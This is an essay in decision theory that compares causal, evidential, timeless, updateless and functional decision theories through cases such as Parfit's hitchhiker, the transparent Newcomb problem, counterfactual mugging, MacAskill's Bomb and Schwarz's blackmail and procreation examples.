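Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case in the principle's favor. A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and the only other driver nearby stops. He offers her a large reward to take him home, where he keeps his money. But he can't lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. She can see this in his face and drives off without him.

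In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and the reward is $100. If she cares only about money, she should stop only if she thinks the chance of payment is above one in five. She treats hitchhikers as black boxes, some of which produce $100 when taken out of the desert and some of which produce nothing, so she isn't rewarding irrationality or honesty. Yudkowsky considers this case the best intuitive reason for letting dispositions matter, because people do try to predict what others will do. He likes to imagine the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions.

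A disposition to pay helps even if the driver sometimes makes mistakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000, the payment is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose she is equally good at recognizing honest promises. Someone disposed to pay can then expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and someone disposed not to pay, 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. With these payoffs, the disposition to pay is better as long as she is right slightly more than half the time. In town, however, a CDT agent keeps the money because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also keeps it, but an FDT agent pays.

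Most people think the man should pay, but perhaps not because of the transfer principle. He made a promise to someone who saved his life, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspect that this moral element influences people's judgments. If other drivers will hear what he did, he also has an ordinary causal reason to protect his reputation. The case tests the principle only if he cares solely about his own survival and money, and expects no further effects from paying. It is then much less obvious that he should pay.

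Applying the transfer principle also requires deciding which dispositions to compare. Yudkowsky notes that a hitchhiker might do best of all by sincerely believing that he will pay and then not paying. If people could have that disposition and drivers couldn't detect it, the principle would make it rational to break the promise. Yudkowsky expects that a wise driver would then ignore what hitchhikers believe about themselves and look for other signs. Even if he is right, the principle supports paying only if the driver can predict well enough who will pay.

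In Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will read her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will reach her account the next morning. She makes no promise to drink, and she can keep the money without drinking. The rules forbid her to arrange an outside incentive, such as a bet that she will drink.

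She would happily be ill for a day in exchange for $1,000,000. But she can foresee tonight that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. Kavka concluded that she can't form the intention to drink it just because the intention would earn her the money, since people can't intend to do what they expect to have no reason to do.

If Kavka is right, someone who rejects the transfer principle may be unable to acquire a profitable disposition by deciding to. Someone who accepts the principle can reason that because the intention is worth having tonight, drinking will be rational tomorrow, and she then gets the $1,000,000. But a belief can be profitable without being true, as the belief that the sky is green would be if someone paid people to hold it.

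The toxin puzzle also differs from Newcomb's problem because the machine rewards an intention, so two people who both pour the toxin away can receive different amounts. The puzzle is therefore not one of the decision-determined problems on which Yudkowsky claims TDT succeeds. A TDT agent would drink if the machine instead modeled her reasoning to predict whether she would actually drink.

### Gauthier's defence and Parfit's rejection

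In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. He compared people who always do what is best for themselves at the time with "constrained maximizers", who keep agreements with others they expect to do the same. Because people can partly tell the two kinds apart, constrained maximizers get opportunities to cooperate that others don't. Gauthier called a disposition rational if and only if someone who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. He also defended the transfer principle, which holds that acts expressing a rational disposition are rational too.

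He thought that if being rational means serving one's aims well, we should judge a person's whole way of choosing by how well it serves her aims. A person who abandons a way of choosing whenever it works against her aims never really had it, so she can't expect its benefits.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates the proposal in terms of plans. If following a plan maximizes expected utility at time t₀, and the plan includes doing A at a later time t₁, then the agent should do A at t₁. This leaves open which earlier time to use as t₀. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box if t₀ is before the prediction and both boxes if t₀ is after it.

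Parfit rejected the transfer principle. He described a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children, one by one, unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. He says he loves his children and so asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality".

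One-boxers can object that the drugged man isn't deliberating at all, whereas they choose one box for a reason. Parfit's other example answers this objection. Two people share an island, and one makes the other work for him by threatening to set off a bomb, which he reliably does if anyone defies him. The victim sees that the threats would stop if he were plainly someone who ignored them, so he becomes convinced that ignoring threats is rational. This almost certainly ends his slavery. But the bomber forgets that the victim has changed and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The victim knows that the threat is real but refuses to hand over the coconut, and they both die.

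The victim was right to make himself a threat-ignorer, because the risk was small and the expected benefit was large. It is very hard to believe that he was also right to die over a coconut. Someone could accept that verdict on the strength of the principle, but then the verdict can't count as support for the principle. Most people who find the principle attractive in the desert case will want to restrict it.

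Gauthier later gave up the claim that acting on the most profitable disposition is always rational, and so avoided its most disturbing verdicts. In *Assure and Threaten*, he held that someone should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker should pay, because he is better off at home without $100 than in the desert with it. A person whose threat has failed to deter someone should not carry it out, because doing so would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Greene objects that an agent who follows this rule will do badly in problems involving threats, since others can predict that the agent will back down.

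Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for linking good dispositions to right acts. They argue that followers of every theory should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange if parents should hide the correct theory from their children. Parfit thought that such a theory need not be false. In his view, a theory about what to do may, in some circumstances, imply that people should stop believing it, and whether they should believe it is separate from whether it is true.

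### Resolutions and strategies

Edward McClennen tried to explain why people should carry out their plans without first changing who they are. Yudkowsky reports McClennen's example of a game in which Row moves first and Column second. Each pair of numbers gives Row's payoff, then Column's. The moves have descriptive names here.

| | Column holds back | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
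| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gets 1 more by exploiting, whatever Row does. Row expects this and plays safe, so both get 2, although both would do better if Row trusted and Column held back. Column might buy a device that prevents him from exploiting. If it costs 0.2, he ends up with 2.8 instead of 2. A "sophisticated" chooser, in McClennen's terms, protects himself like this against what he expects to do later. A "resolute" chooser resolves to hold back and then does, which gives him the full 3. But Row has to know about the resolution. If Row doesn't believe in it and plays safe, a resolute Column gets only 1.

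McClennen developed this view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). An agent who knows in advance that she will face Newcomb's problem can resolve to take one box, and resolute choice then requires her to keep that resolution. The view's weakness, as Greene points out, is that it applies only if she has made a resolution. If she first hears about the predictor when the boxes are in front of her, she has no resolution to keep and takes both boxes.

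Yudkowsky's character Reena tries to overcome this. She is a resolute CDT agent who expects to face predictors but doesn't know in what circumstances. She therefore resolves that in any decision-determined problem where CDT does badly, she will do what Gloria would do. The resolution covers problems she didn't foresee, as long as the predictor examines her after she makes it. It also lets a one-boxer say she is keeping an earlier commitment, without claiming that taking one box is rational in itself. TDT's claim is stronger, since it applies to people who have never made such a commitment.

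Christopher Meacham's *Binding and its Consequences* (2010) uses hypothetical commitments instead of actual ones. In his "cohesive" decision theory, an agent acts on the strategy that she would have bound herself to before she had any evidence. The strategy S assigns an act to every possible decision problem, and the agent chooses S to maximize its cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(S) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : S) · u(wᵢ)

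Here each wᵢ is a possible world, u(wᵢ) is its value, and ic gives the agent's initial credences, her probabilities before she has learned anything. Meacham uses the colon to leave open whether a strategy's connection to a world is causal or evidential.

Greene argues that neither reading fully satisfies a one-boxer. The evidential reading gives the wrong answer in medical cases like the chewing-gum problem. The causal reading handles those cases but may not recommend one-boxing. Suppose the predictor makes her prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. From a standpoint with no evidence, the agent doesn't know whether noon has passed. A one-boxing strategy gains about $1,000,000 if it hasn't and costs $1,000 if it has, so one-boxing is better only if the probability that it hasn't is above about 0.001. Nobody knows how to assign that probability without evidence, and it is odd that the right choice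 should depend on it. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem, because it ranks outputs by their logical consequences and doesn't need to place the agent before or after the prediction.

### Judging theories by their results

Greene approaches the choice between such theories by comparing a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who varies the treatment and controls for everything else. The decision theorist runs thought experiments instead, and has to decide what to vary in them.

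In Newcomb's problem, one experiment would vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more than one-boxing. Another experiment would vary the decision theory that agents follow and hold fixed everything the theory doesn't cause. The prediction then changes with the theory, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more. Greene notes that both experiments measure causal effects. On his account, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about causation and expected utility but disagree about what to test.

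He favors testing theories, and counts a theory as successful in a problem if its followers get the highest average payout over many hypothetical trials. The agents in these trials must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time and ability to think, and their theory may affect their payoffs only through what it leads them to do. This last condition excludes a demon who kills CDT agents for being CDT agents, which would ruin the test in the same way that poisoning only the patients who received a drug would ruin a drug trial. In a medical case, changing an agent's theory doesn't change who has the harmful condition, so a successful theory doesn't tell people to give up a harmless pleasure.

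This "success-first" view is a standard for judging decision theories and doesn't settle which boxes to take. Someone can accept it and find FDT unsuccessful, or accept FDT for other reasons. Greene isn't entirely satisfied with Gauthier's, McClennen's or Meacham's theory, and he suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

He borrows his method from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and promised them a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either. Pairs who choose at random match half the time, but most people say heads, so they match more often. Schelling thought the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever its rationale.

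But to get from a successful theory to a rational act, Greene needs the further premise that the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best in the experiment. This is the transfer principle with "decision theory" in place of "disposition". He accepts it because false beliefs, lack of ability and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and it would be odd if rationality were another obstacle.

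Greene is right that causal theorists can't escape this by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, since she doesn't care how anyone reasons. The problem can also arise without a predictor. In the Satan's Apple puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each slice is worth eating whatever she does about the others, but if she eats infinitely many, God expels her from the garden. Making the best choice about every slice therefore gets her expelled. Parfit could accept all this and say that rationality is sometimes an obstacle to success. Greene's premise expresses a reasonable hope about rationality, but someone who doesn't share that hope has no reason to accept the premise.

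Greene's experiments also give TDT less support than they might seem to. They begin when an agent could first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the theory the agent adopts can't affect it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. A TDT agent would still take one box in that case, as long as the prediction came from a model of its reasoning.

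### Building an agent and choosing an act

Schwarz raises a similar issue about FDT's successes in general. He accepts that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. He takes this as advice for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. The engineer can affect which problems the agent will face, because others respond to how it is built. An agent already facing a problem can't change which problem it faces, so Schwarz thinks it is better to test the theories by comparing their results across many decision problems, however those problems arose. By that test, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, though he can't prove the test is the right one.

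MacAskill makes much the same charge in his critique of FDT. He suggests replacing FDT with a "global" form of CDT, which judges acts, characters, rules and decision procedures separately, each by its own causal effects. On this view, the best procedure to build into a machine can produce acts that aren't the best available when the machine performs them. This isn't a contradiction, because one judgment is about the procedure and the other is about the acts.

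Schwarz argues that even the engineer has an alternative to FDT, which is to build a CDT agent with different desires. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10 years. Suppose each cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. If the other stays silent, staying silent too makes the total 2 years instead of 10. If the other confesses, the total is 10 years either way. So a CDT agent who cares this much about her clone has no reason to confess. A CDT hitchhiker who hated breaking promises would likewise pay the driver. Schwarz admits that such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem almost never arises in worlds like ours.

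This is a good answer to the claim that only a new decision theory can explain why cooperative agents do well. It doesn't help an engineer who has to serve a fixed set of goals, because she would have to change what the agent wants.

FDT doesn't always give the engineer's answer either. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. An engineer would build the man to have none, because his disposition has no effect on his father. Under FDT, the man considers what would follow if everyone who runs the function did as he does, not just the effects of his own disposition.

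Yudkowsky expected some readers to admire the disposition but still reject the act. He imagines Abby, who has a brain fault that makes her pick the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. No other choice feels sensible to her. She takes an 8% chance of $100 over a 90% chance of $10,000 because "eight" comes before "ninety". Abby may work out that agents who take the 90% gamble do much better, yet insist that taking it would be absurd. Yudkowsky warns that people who judge each new theory by whether its choices look right under their present one can never discover that their present theory is faulty.

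That warning is sound, but Abby can find her mistake more simply, without the transfer principle. Of the four gambles, taking the 90% chance would cause her to win more on average, so the better disposition leads to the act with better effects. For a two-boxer, the better disposition is to take one box, but taking both has better effects. The friend who can see into the closed box would tell her to take both, and would also tell Abby to take the 90% gamble.

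### Ranking acts directly

TDT and FDT can be defended against the charge that they confuse building an agent with choosing an act, because both evaluate the choice itself. At eight o'clock, the agent compares taking one box with taking both by supposing each in turn as its output. It does not first pick the best disposition and then use the transfer principle to infer that it should act accordingly. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, FDT's agent asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude, which is a question about what to do now.

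The reply accurately describes TDT and FDT. It treats them as rivals to CDT about the same choice, and they can't be refuted just by pointing out that good dispositions can produce bad acts. The whole dispute then depends on the assumption that an act's logical consequences count in its favor in the way its effects do. A LessWrong commenter told Schwarz that in some problems, what a person would do in a situation that never arises matters as much as what she actually does. Schwarz responded that he understood this but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

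Yudkowsky and Soares usually support the assumption by appealing to FDT's better performance, which they call their primary case for the theory. They also say that the argument from precommitment gets its force from the argument from utility. But performance favors FDT only under a standard of winning that causal theorists reject, and an agent's earlier approval of one-boxing supports the later act only if the transfer principle holds. A defender who uses neither argument needs some other reason to count logical consequences.

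Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* (2024) that everyone is in this position. They think the advice to follow whichever norms win gives very little guidance, because people can't say what counts as winning without further assumptions, and that those assumptions have to rest on principles that aren't themselves justified by the results of following them. Their argument applies to CDT as much as to TDT, so it doesn't favor either theory, but it does mean TDT's supporters should say which principle they rely on.

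One possible argument for FDT that doesn't rest on payoffs is that agents should avoid absurd suppositions. When Carl, the CDT agent, considers taking one box against a perfect predictor, he imagines the predictor making a mistake at exactly that moment. Schwarz denies that Carl must be imagining anything impossible, since Carl can also suppose that his decision function returned "one box". More importantly, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT agents also imagine impossible things, such as having seen something different from what they saw. Their argument comes back to payoffs when they say that the only difference is practical: Carl complains about predictors while the FDT agent gets rich.

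Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, much as Yudkowsky did about Gardner's prime number, that any objection to the idea of controlling a fixed output applies equally to controlling an act in a deterministic world. This argument defends TDT against a charge of incoherence, but they conclude that it can't decide between the theories.

A better candidate is that agents should act on what they believe. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a story in which Death has perfectly predicted where a woman in Damascus will be tomorrow, and will meet her there. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. For $1, someone offers her a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If she chooses the city by flipping the coin, she has a 50% chance of surviving. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. Whatever probability she gives to Death being in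 Damascus, at least one city seems to offer a 50% chance of survival or better, so she won't pay $1 for the coin, even though she is certain that she will die without it.

Her refusal is hard to defend, and the criticism doesn't depend on comparing her with richer people or on what she would have approved of earlier. Schwarz says that most causal theorists wouldn't agree that CDT gets such cases wrong. But even if they are mistaken, an EDT agent would buy the coin too. The case supports paying attention to reliable connections between acts and predictions. It doesn't explain why a connection through a shared computation should count but one through a shared gene should not, and TDT needs that distinction to recommend both chewing the gum and taking one box.

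Yudkowsky offers a principle, "determinative symmetry", that would correctly distinguish the prediction from the gene. Under this principle, everything that depends on an agent's decision, as far as the agent knows, should help to determine that decision. The prediction should therefore count, because it depends on what the agent's computation returns, and the gene should not, because it doesn't. The principle is attractive, but causal theorists can accept it in full, because they take "depends on" to mean "is an effect of".

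The choice between these readings is hardest to avoid with an exact copy. Two copies with the same evidence and goals must reach the same conclusion, so any right answer for one is right for both. A TDT agent infers that she is choosing for the pair, so she cooperates. A causal theorist can agree that both copies should reach the same conclusion but say that they should defect, since neither copy's choice affects the other's.

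## Cases in which the agent already knows the facts

Two exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma choose without knowing what the other does, and a player in Newcomb's problem chooses without knowing what is in the closed box. A TDT agent in either case can therefore say that, as far as she knows, her output determines what the other copy does or what the box contains. This is harder to say once she has looked in the box.

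Gibbard and Harper described such a case in 1978, and Yudkowsky quotes it at length. Each subject opens the closed box first, sees what it holds, and then decides whether to also take the $1,000 in the other box. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find $1,000,000 in the closed box, and all but 100 of these leave the $1,000 behind. They explain that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Later versions make both boxes transparent, so the case is usually called the transparent Newcomb problem.

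Gibbard and Harper judged these 9,900 people irrational under both CDT and EDT. Someone who can see the million knows that she has it, so her choice can neither affect whether she has it nor give her evidence about it, and taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. They used the case against the argument from riches. If the wealth of one-boxers showed that one-boxing is rational, the wealth of these people would show that someone with a million dollars in her hands should turn down another $1,000. They found that absurd and concluded that the argument must be flawed.

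Yudkowsky replies that the absurdity comes from how the choice looks to someone who already reasons as CDT or EDT does. It can't come from the outcome, since the people who leave the $1,000 are rich. This repeats his complaint about Abby, and he supports it by noting that people sometimes overrule their own sense of what is reasonable. They read about experiments on cognitive biases and decide to reason differently. Physics students learn that space is curved, although Kant thought the mind could conceive of it only as flat. As in the argument from riches, Yudkowsky prefers to judge by outcomes.

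He is right that a feeling of absurdity can be mistaken. But looking at outcomes doesn't settle this case, because two comparisons favor different choices. People who would leave the $1,000 are far richer on average than people who would take it. Among those who find the million, however, the 100 who also take the $1,000 are richer than the rest by that amount.

### What timeless decision theory recommends

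TDT may not agree with the people who leave the $1,000. Its 2009 formula has the agent take the rest of the universe as given, and that seems to include the million dollars she can see. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that the box is full, if the agent sets her output to "take the $1,000", the predictor has made a rare mistake and the agent gets $1,001,000. If she sets her output to "leave it", she gets $1,000,000. She therefore takes the $1,000, and because the predictor can work this out, agents like her nearly always find the box empty. If the predictor never errs, "take it" contradicts what the agent sees, and the formula gives no value for it.

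The agent could instead use what she sees only to learn about things that don't depend on her output, and recompute everything that does. The contents of the box depend on her output through the prediction. If she supposes that she takes the $1,000, she will therefore conclude that the box would probably be empty, and she will leave the money. Yudkowsky wants this verdict. He thinks any reflectively consistent theory must give it, because an agent who thought about the problem before the prediction would want to be someone who leaves the $1,000. A theory is reflectively consistent if its followers don't wish they had a different decision procedure. But to reach this verdict, the agent has to treat a box she can see is full as one her choice could still empty.

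### Choosing without updating

TDT's successors get the same result in a more principled way. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory, whose agent never revises its probabilities in light of what it observes. The agent runs a program S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and perceptions and must return an output Y. The agent also has a list of programs that the world might be, and preferences about how each of them runs. For each possible Y, it estimates how these programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest total:

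Σ[E] P_Y(E) · U(E)

Here E is a complete history of how all the programs run, P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if the output is Y, and U(E) is its value to the agent. The agent learns from the input which of its outputs it is choosing, but doesn't use the input to rule out any program. In a 2010 revision, the agent chooses a whole policy, with an output for every input it might receive.

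An agent like this can still learn from experience. Dai imagines an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the color drawn. After one red ball, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so an answer of 4/9 scores best on average over all the orders of drawing that begin with red. An ordinary Bayesian, who updates, gives the same answer. The two kinds of agent differ only when what the agent would do on one input affects what happens in histories where it receives a different one.

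FDT has the same feature. CDT's rule conditions on the observation x, while FDT's uses x only to identify which output the agent is choosing. In the transparent Newcomb problem, suppose that the predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, and that everyone takes the $1,000 on seeing an empty box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the two policies have these expected payoffs:

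- Leave the $1,000 if the box is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take it in either case: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even while looking at the million.

### Paying for a coin that landed the wrong way

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) distinguishes TDT from these successors more clearly. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a superhuman and perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin, then approaches someone who has never heard of the game. It tells her that the coin came up tails and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. They will never meet again, and nothing good will come of paying.

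Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. An updateless agent still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, so it pays. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that CDT and EDT both refuse and that TDT's answer "seems undefined".

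The earlier calculation suggests that TDT as first formulated should refuse to pay. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent could reach the profitable choice by recomputing whatever depends on her output, including the contents of the box, but here the coin doesn't depend on her output. Once she has updated on its landing tails, changing her output changes only what Omega would have predicted after heads, and she gives heads a probability of zero. To justify paying, she has to count a possibility that she knows didn't happen and that her choice didn't prevent.

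People's reactions to the case vary with how it is described. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of life and often made such offers, but in that version paying has ordinary benefits later. A commenter under Nesov's post gave a more everyday example. A woman is out when a company offers the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100 each, so her neighbor buys one for her, and it loses. Most people would feel that she owes him $100. Other commenters pointed out that she also has a friendship to maintain, and that the neighbor's purchase didn't depend on a prediction that she would repay him.

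The calculation also depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent is bound to meet one of the two, and meets No-mega with probability p, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Updateless theory would take this probability into account, so No-mega doesn't refute it. But an agent facing Omega then has to give weight to a No-mega who hasn't appeared, just as it gives weight to the heads that didn't come up.

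A symmetrical version makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents who would pay in both cases gain $9,900 every time, and agents who would refuse in both gain nothing, so paying doesn't require accepting a loss in one case for a gain in the other. But an agent who knows she would decide the same way in both cases can infer from her own payment that she will get the $10,000, even after updating on the coin. This version therefore supports linking one's choices, as TDT does, more than it supports refusing to update.

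### Bomb

In these examples the agent loses $100 or $1,000. The stakes are higher in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box he would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

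CDT and EDT both tell him to pay the $100, and so does TDT if it updates on what he sees. FDT tells him to take Left. Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for the agent to lose as his life. The two policies compare like this:

| What the agent does on seeing a bomb | How often he sees one | What happens then | Expected cost in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | Once in 10²⁴ | He dies | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
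| Takes Right | All but once in 10²⁴ | He pays $100 | About $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy if D ÷ 10²⁴ is less than $100, which means D must be less than $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If the agent values his life at $1,000,000, as in the version of Parfit's hitchhiker that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the expected cost of taking Left is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. Yet he has already seen the bomb, and he will certainly burn if he takes Left now.

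MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each action would bring him should take the action that brings the most utility. Such an agent has no risks to weigh, so MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy the principle. Some people hold that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, but he answers that an agent can be certain of his own evidence, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would work just as well. He finds FDT's verdict here less plausible than the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT.

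The predictor can't be as reliable as the story claims for every possible agent, because if an agent's policy were to do the opposite of whatever the note said, no honest note could be correct. The story also doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a note and a bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fills this gap by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. With that change, the calculation works, and taking Left is still the right choice under FDT. The post suggests treating theories like FDT as advice about what to commit to. Read that way, they give a causal theorist little to object to, because a causal theorist who could commit before the prediction would also commit to taking Left.

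### Blackmail and procreation

Schwarz raises the same kind of objection with a more familiar case. Donald has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and Stormy finds out. She can expose him, but then everyone will know that she is a blackmailer, so she will threaten him only if she expects him to pay. People who would refuse are therefore less likely to be threatened, which is why Donald should refuse according to FDT. Schwarz supposes that a single payment of $1 would end the matter for good, that Stormy predicts people's reactions extremely reliably but not perfectly, and that Donald will never be in this position again. Schwarz says that Donald would be insane not to pay, since he has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it.

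The case also shows something odd in FDT's method, which is that it rates an act mostly by situations in which nobody performs it. FDT favors refusing because, if the function returned "refuse", Stormy would probably have made no threat and Donald would have had nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT can't be based on what would happen, in the ordinary sense, if Donald refused now, though Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it is.

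His Procreation case, about the man whose father may have followed FDT, is similar, except that the fact the agent knows is that he exists. Suppose a happy childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 10, and never existing 0. Suppose also that there is a 95% chance that his father followed FDT, and that otherwise his father would have had a child anyway. If FDT recommends having children, the man exists and is miserable, which is worth 10. If it recommends having none, he has only a 5% chance of existing, which is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. So FDT recommends having children. If he updated on his existence, he would instead be comparing 10 for having children with 100 for having none.

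Procreation is in one way worse for FDT than Bomb. In Bomb, agents who would take Left hardly ever see a bomb, so their policy almost never harms them. But in Procreation, everyone in an FDT-following family who faces the choice ends up miserable. A defender can reply that most of them wouldn't exist without the policy, but this will persuade only someone who agrees that a man deciding whether to have children should treat his own birth as still undecided.

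### How defenders reply

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) answers Bomb by appealing to subjunctive dependence. If the function that the agent shares with the predictor's simulation returns "Left", there is no bomb, barring a one-in-10²⁴ error. This correctly explains why FDT recommends Left, but MacAskill describes the reasoning in the same way and rejects it, so a reader can understand how FDT reaches the verdict and still find it incredible.

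Other defenders deny that they give up a guaranteed payoff. They reason that exact copies must make the same choice, and they extend this reasoning to someone who has reached town and is deciding whether to pay the driver who rescued him. If the driver predicts accurately, only people who pay ever reach town. When the rescued man imagines not paying, he should therefore imagine himself dying in the desert, which makes paying the action with the highest payoff. On this view, both sides can accept MacAskill's principle, and they disagree about what would happen if he didn't pay.

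This makes the disagreement clearer, but it gives the critic a simpler objection. The man is already in the town, so the claim that he would be in the desert if he kept his money seems plainly false. It may be worse for a theory to be wrong about what would happen than to have a strange view about what is rational. Some defenders accept that this objection is fair but insist that the objection based on Guaranteed Payoffs is not.

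They argue for imagining things this way with an example. Suppose someone may have either a cookie or a knock on the head, and the terms of the offer state that she will choose the knock. If she takes the cookie, the terms are false and don't settle what she would get, so someone has to add what happens then. The hitchhiker and bomb problems include this information. A driver who expects no payment leaves the hitchhiker in the desert, and a predictor who expects Left leaves out the bomb.

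Real predictors make mistakes, so the agent facing the bomb can consider two cases. If the predictor reasoned badly, everyone agrees that he should take Right. If she reasoned correctly, he cannot take Left while there is a bomb in it, because under the terms of the problem she would then have put no bomb there. Defenders argue that all the theories combine such cases by weighting each by its probability, so any disagreement must be about the case in which she reasoned correctly.

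A critic can answer that the two cases don't have fixed weights. The agent can see the bomb, so if he takes Left, the predictor was wrong and he is in the case where everyone agrees that he should have taken Right. Defenders reply that this treats the predictor's accuracy as something the agent controls, which it isn't. That reply is reasonable for people who also refuse to choose an action just because it would be good news about their genes. But the critic doesn't have to claim that the agent controls her accuracy. The critic can say that it is already settled, along with the bomb, and that taking Left would only reveal a mistake she made long ago. Defenders let the bomb vary with the choice and hold the predictor's accuracy fixed, even though the agent has seen the bomb and knows about her accuracy only from her record.

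Another reply is that the last person in Bomb may be the simulation rather than the real agent. If the simulation also saw a bomb, someone who would take Left and is looking at a bomb is almost certainly the simulation, and by taking Left he keeps the bomb out of the real box. That gives him a causal reason to take Left, as long as he cares about the real agent. If he cares only about himself, whichever of the two he is, he will still want to avoid the fire. One supporter of updateless theory concedes that the theory can't accommodate this sort of selfishness, which people may well have, but sees no need to build it into an AI.

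Defenders also attack Guaranteed Payoffs directly. Suppose a good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against the agent's $1. She will pay only if she predicts he would have paid had he lost. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. But once he has lost, he knows all the relevant facts, so under Guaranteed Payoffs he should keep his dollar. Someone who follows the principle therefore never collects. Under the same principle, the hitchhiker should keep his money. Anyone who thinks the bettor and the hitchhiker should pay, apart from any promise they made, already rejects Guaranteed Payoffs.

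### Doubts about both positions

Someone can find it absurd to defect against an exact copy, and so reject CDT, without being convinced that the agent should take Left. Such a person might want to take one box when it is closed and both boxes when they are transparent. EDT gives this advice, but the position is hard to keep stable. Anyone who follows it would pay to avoid looking in the boxes before choosing, since seeing the contents would change his choice and a good predictor would know that. He would also want to modify himself before meeting the driver in the hitchhiker case. The friend who can see into the closed box always knows that taking both would yield $1,000 more. If certainty about the contents is a decisive reason to take both, it is odd for the agent to ignore what he knows the friend would tell him.

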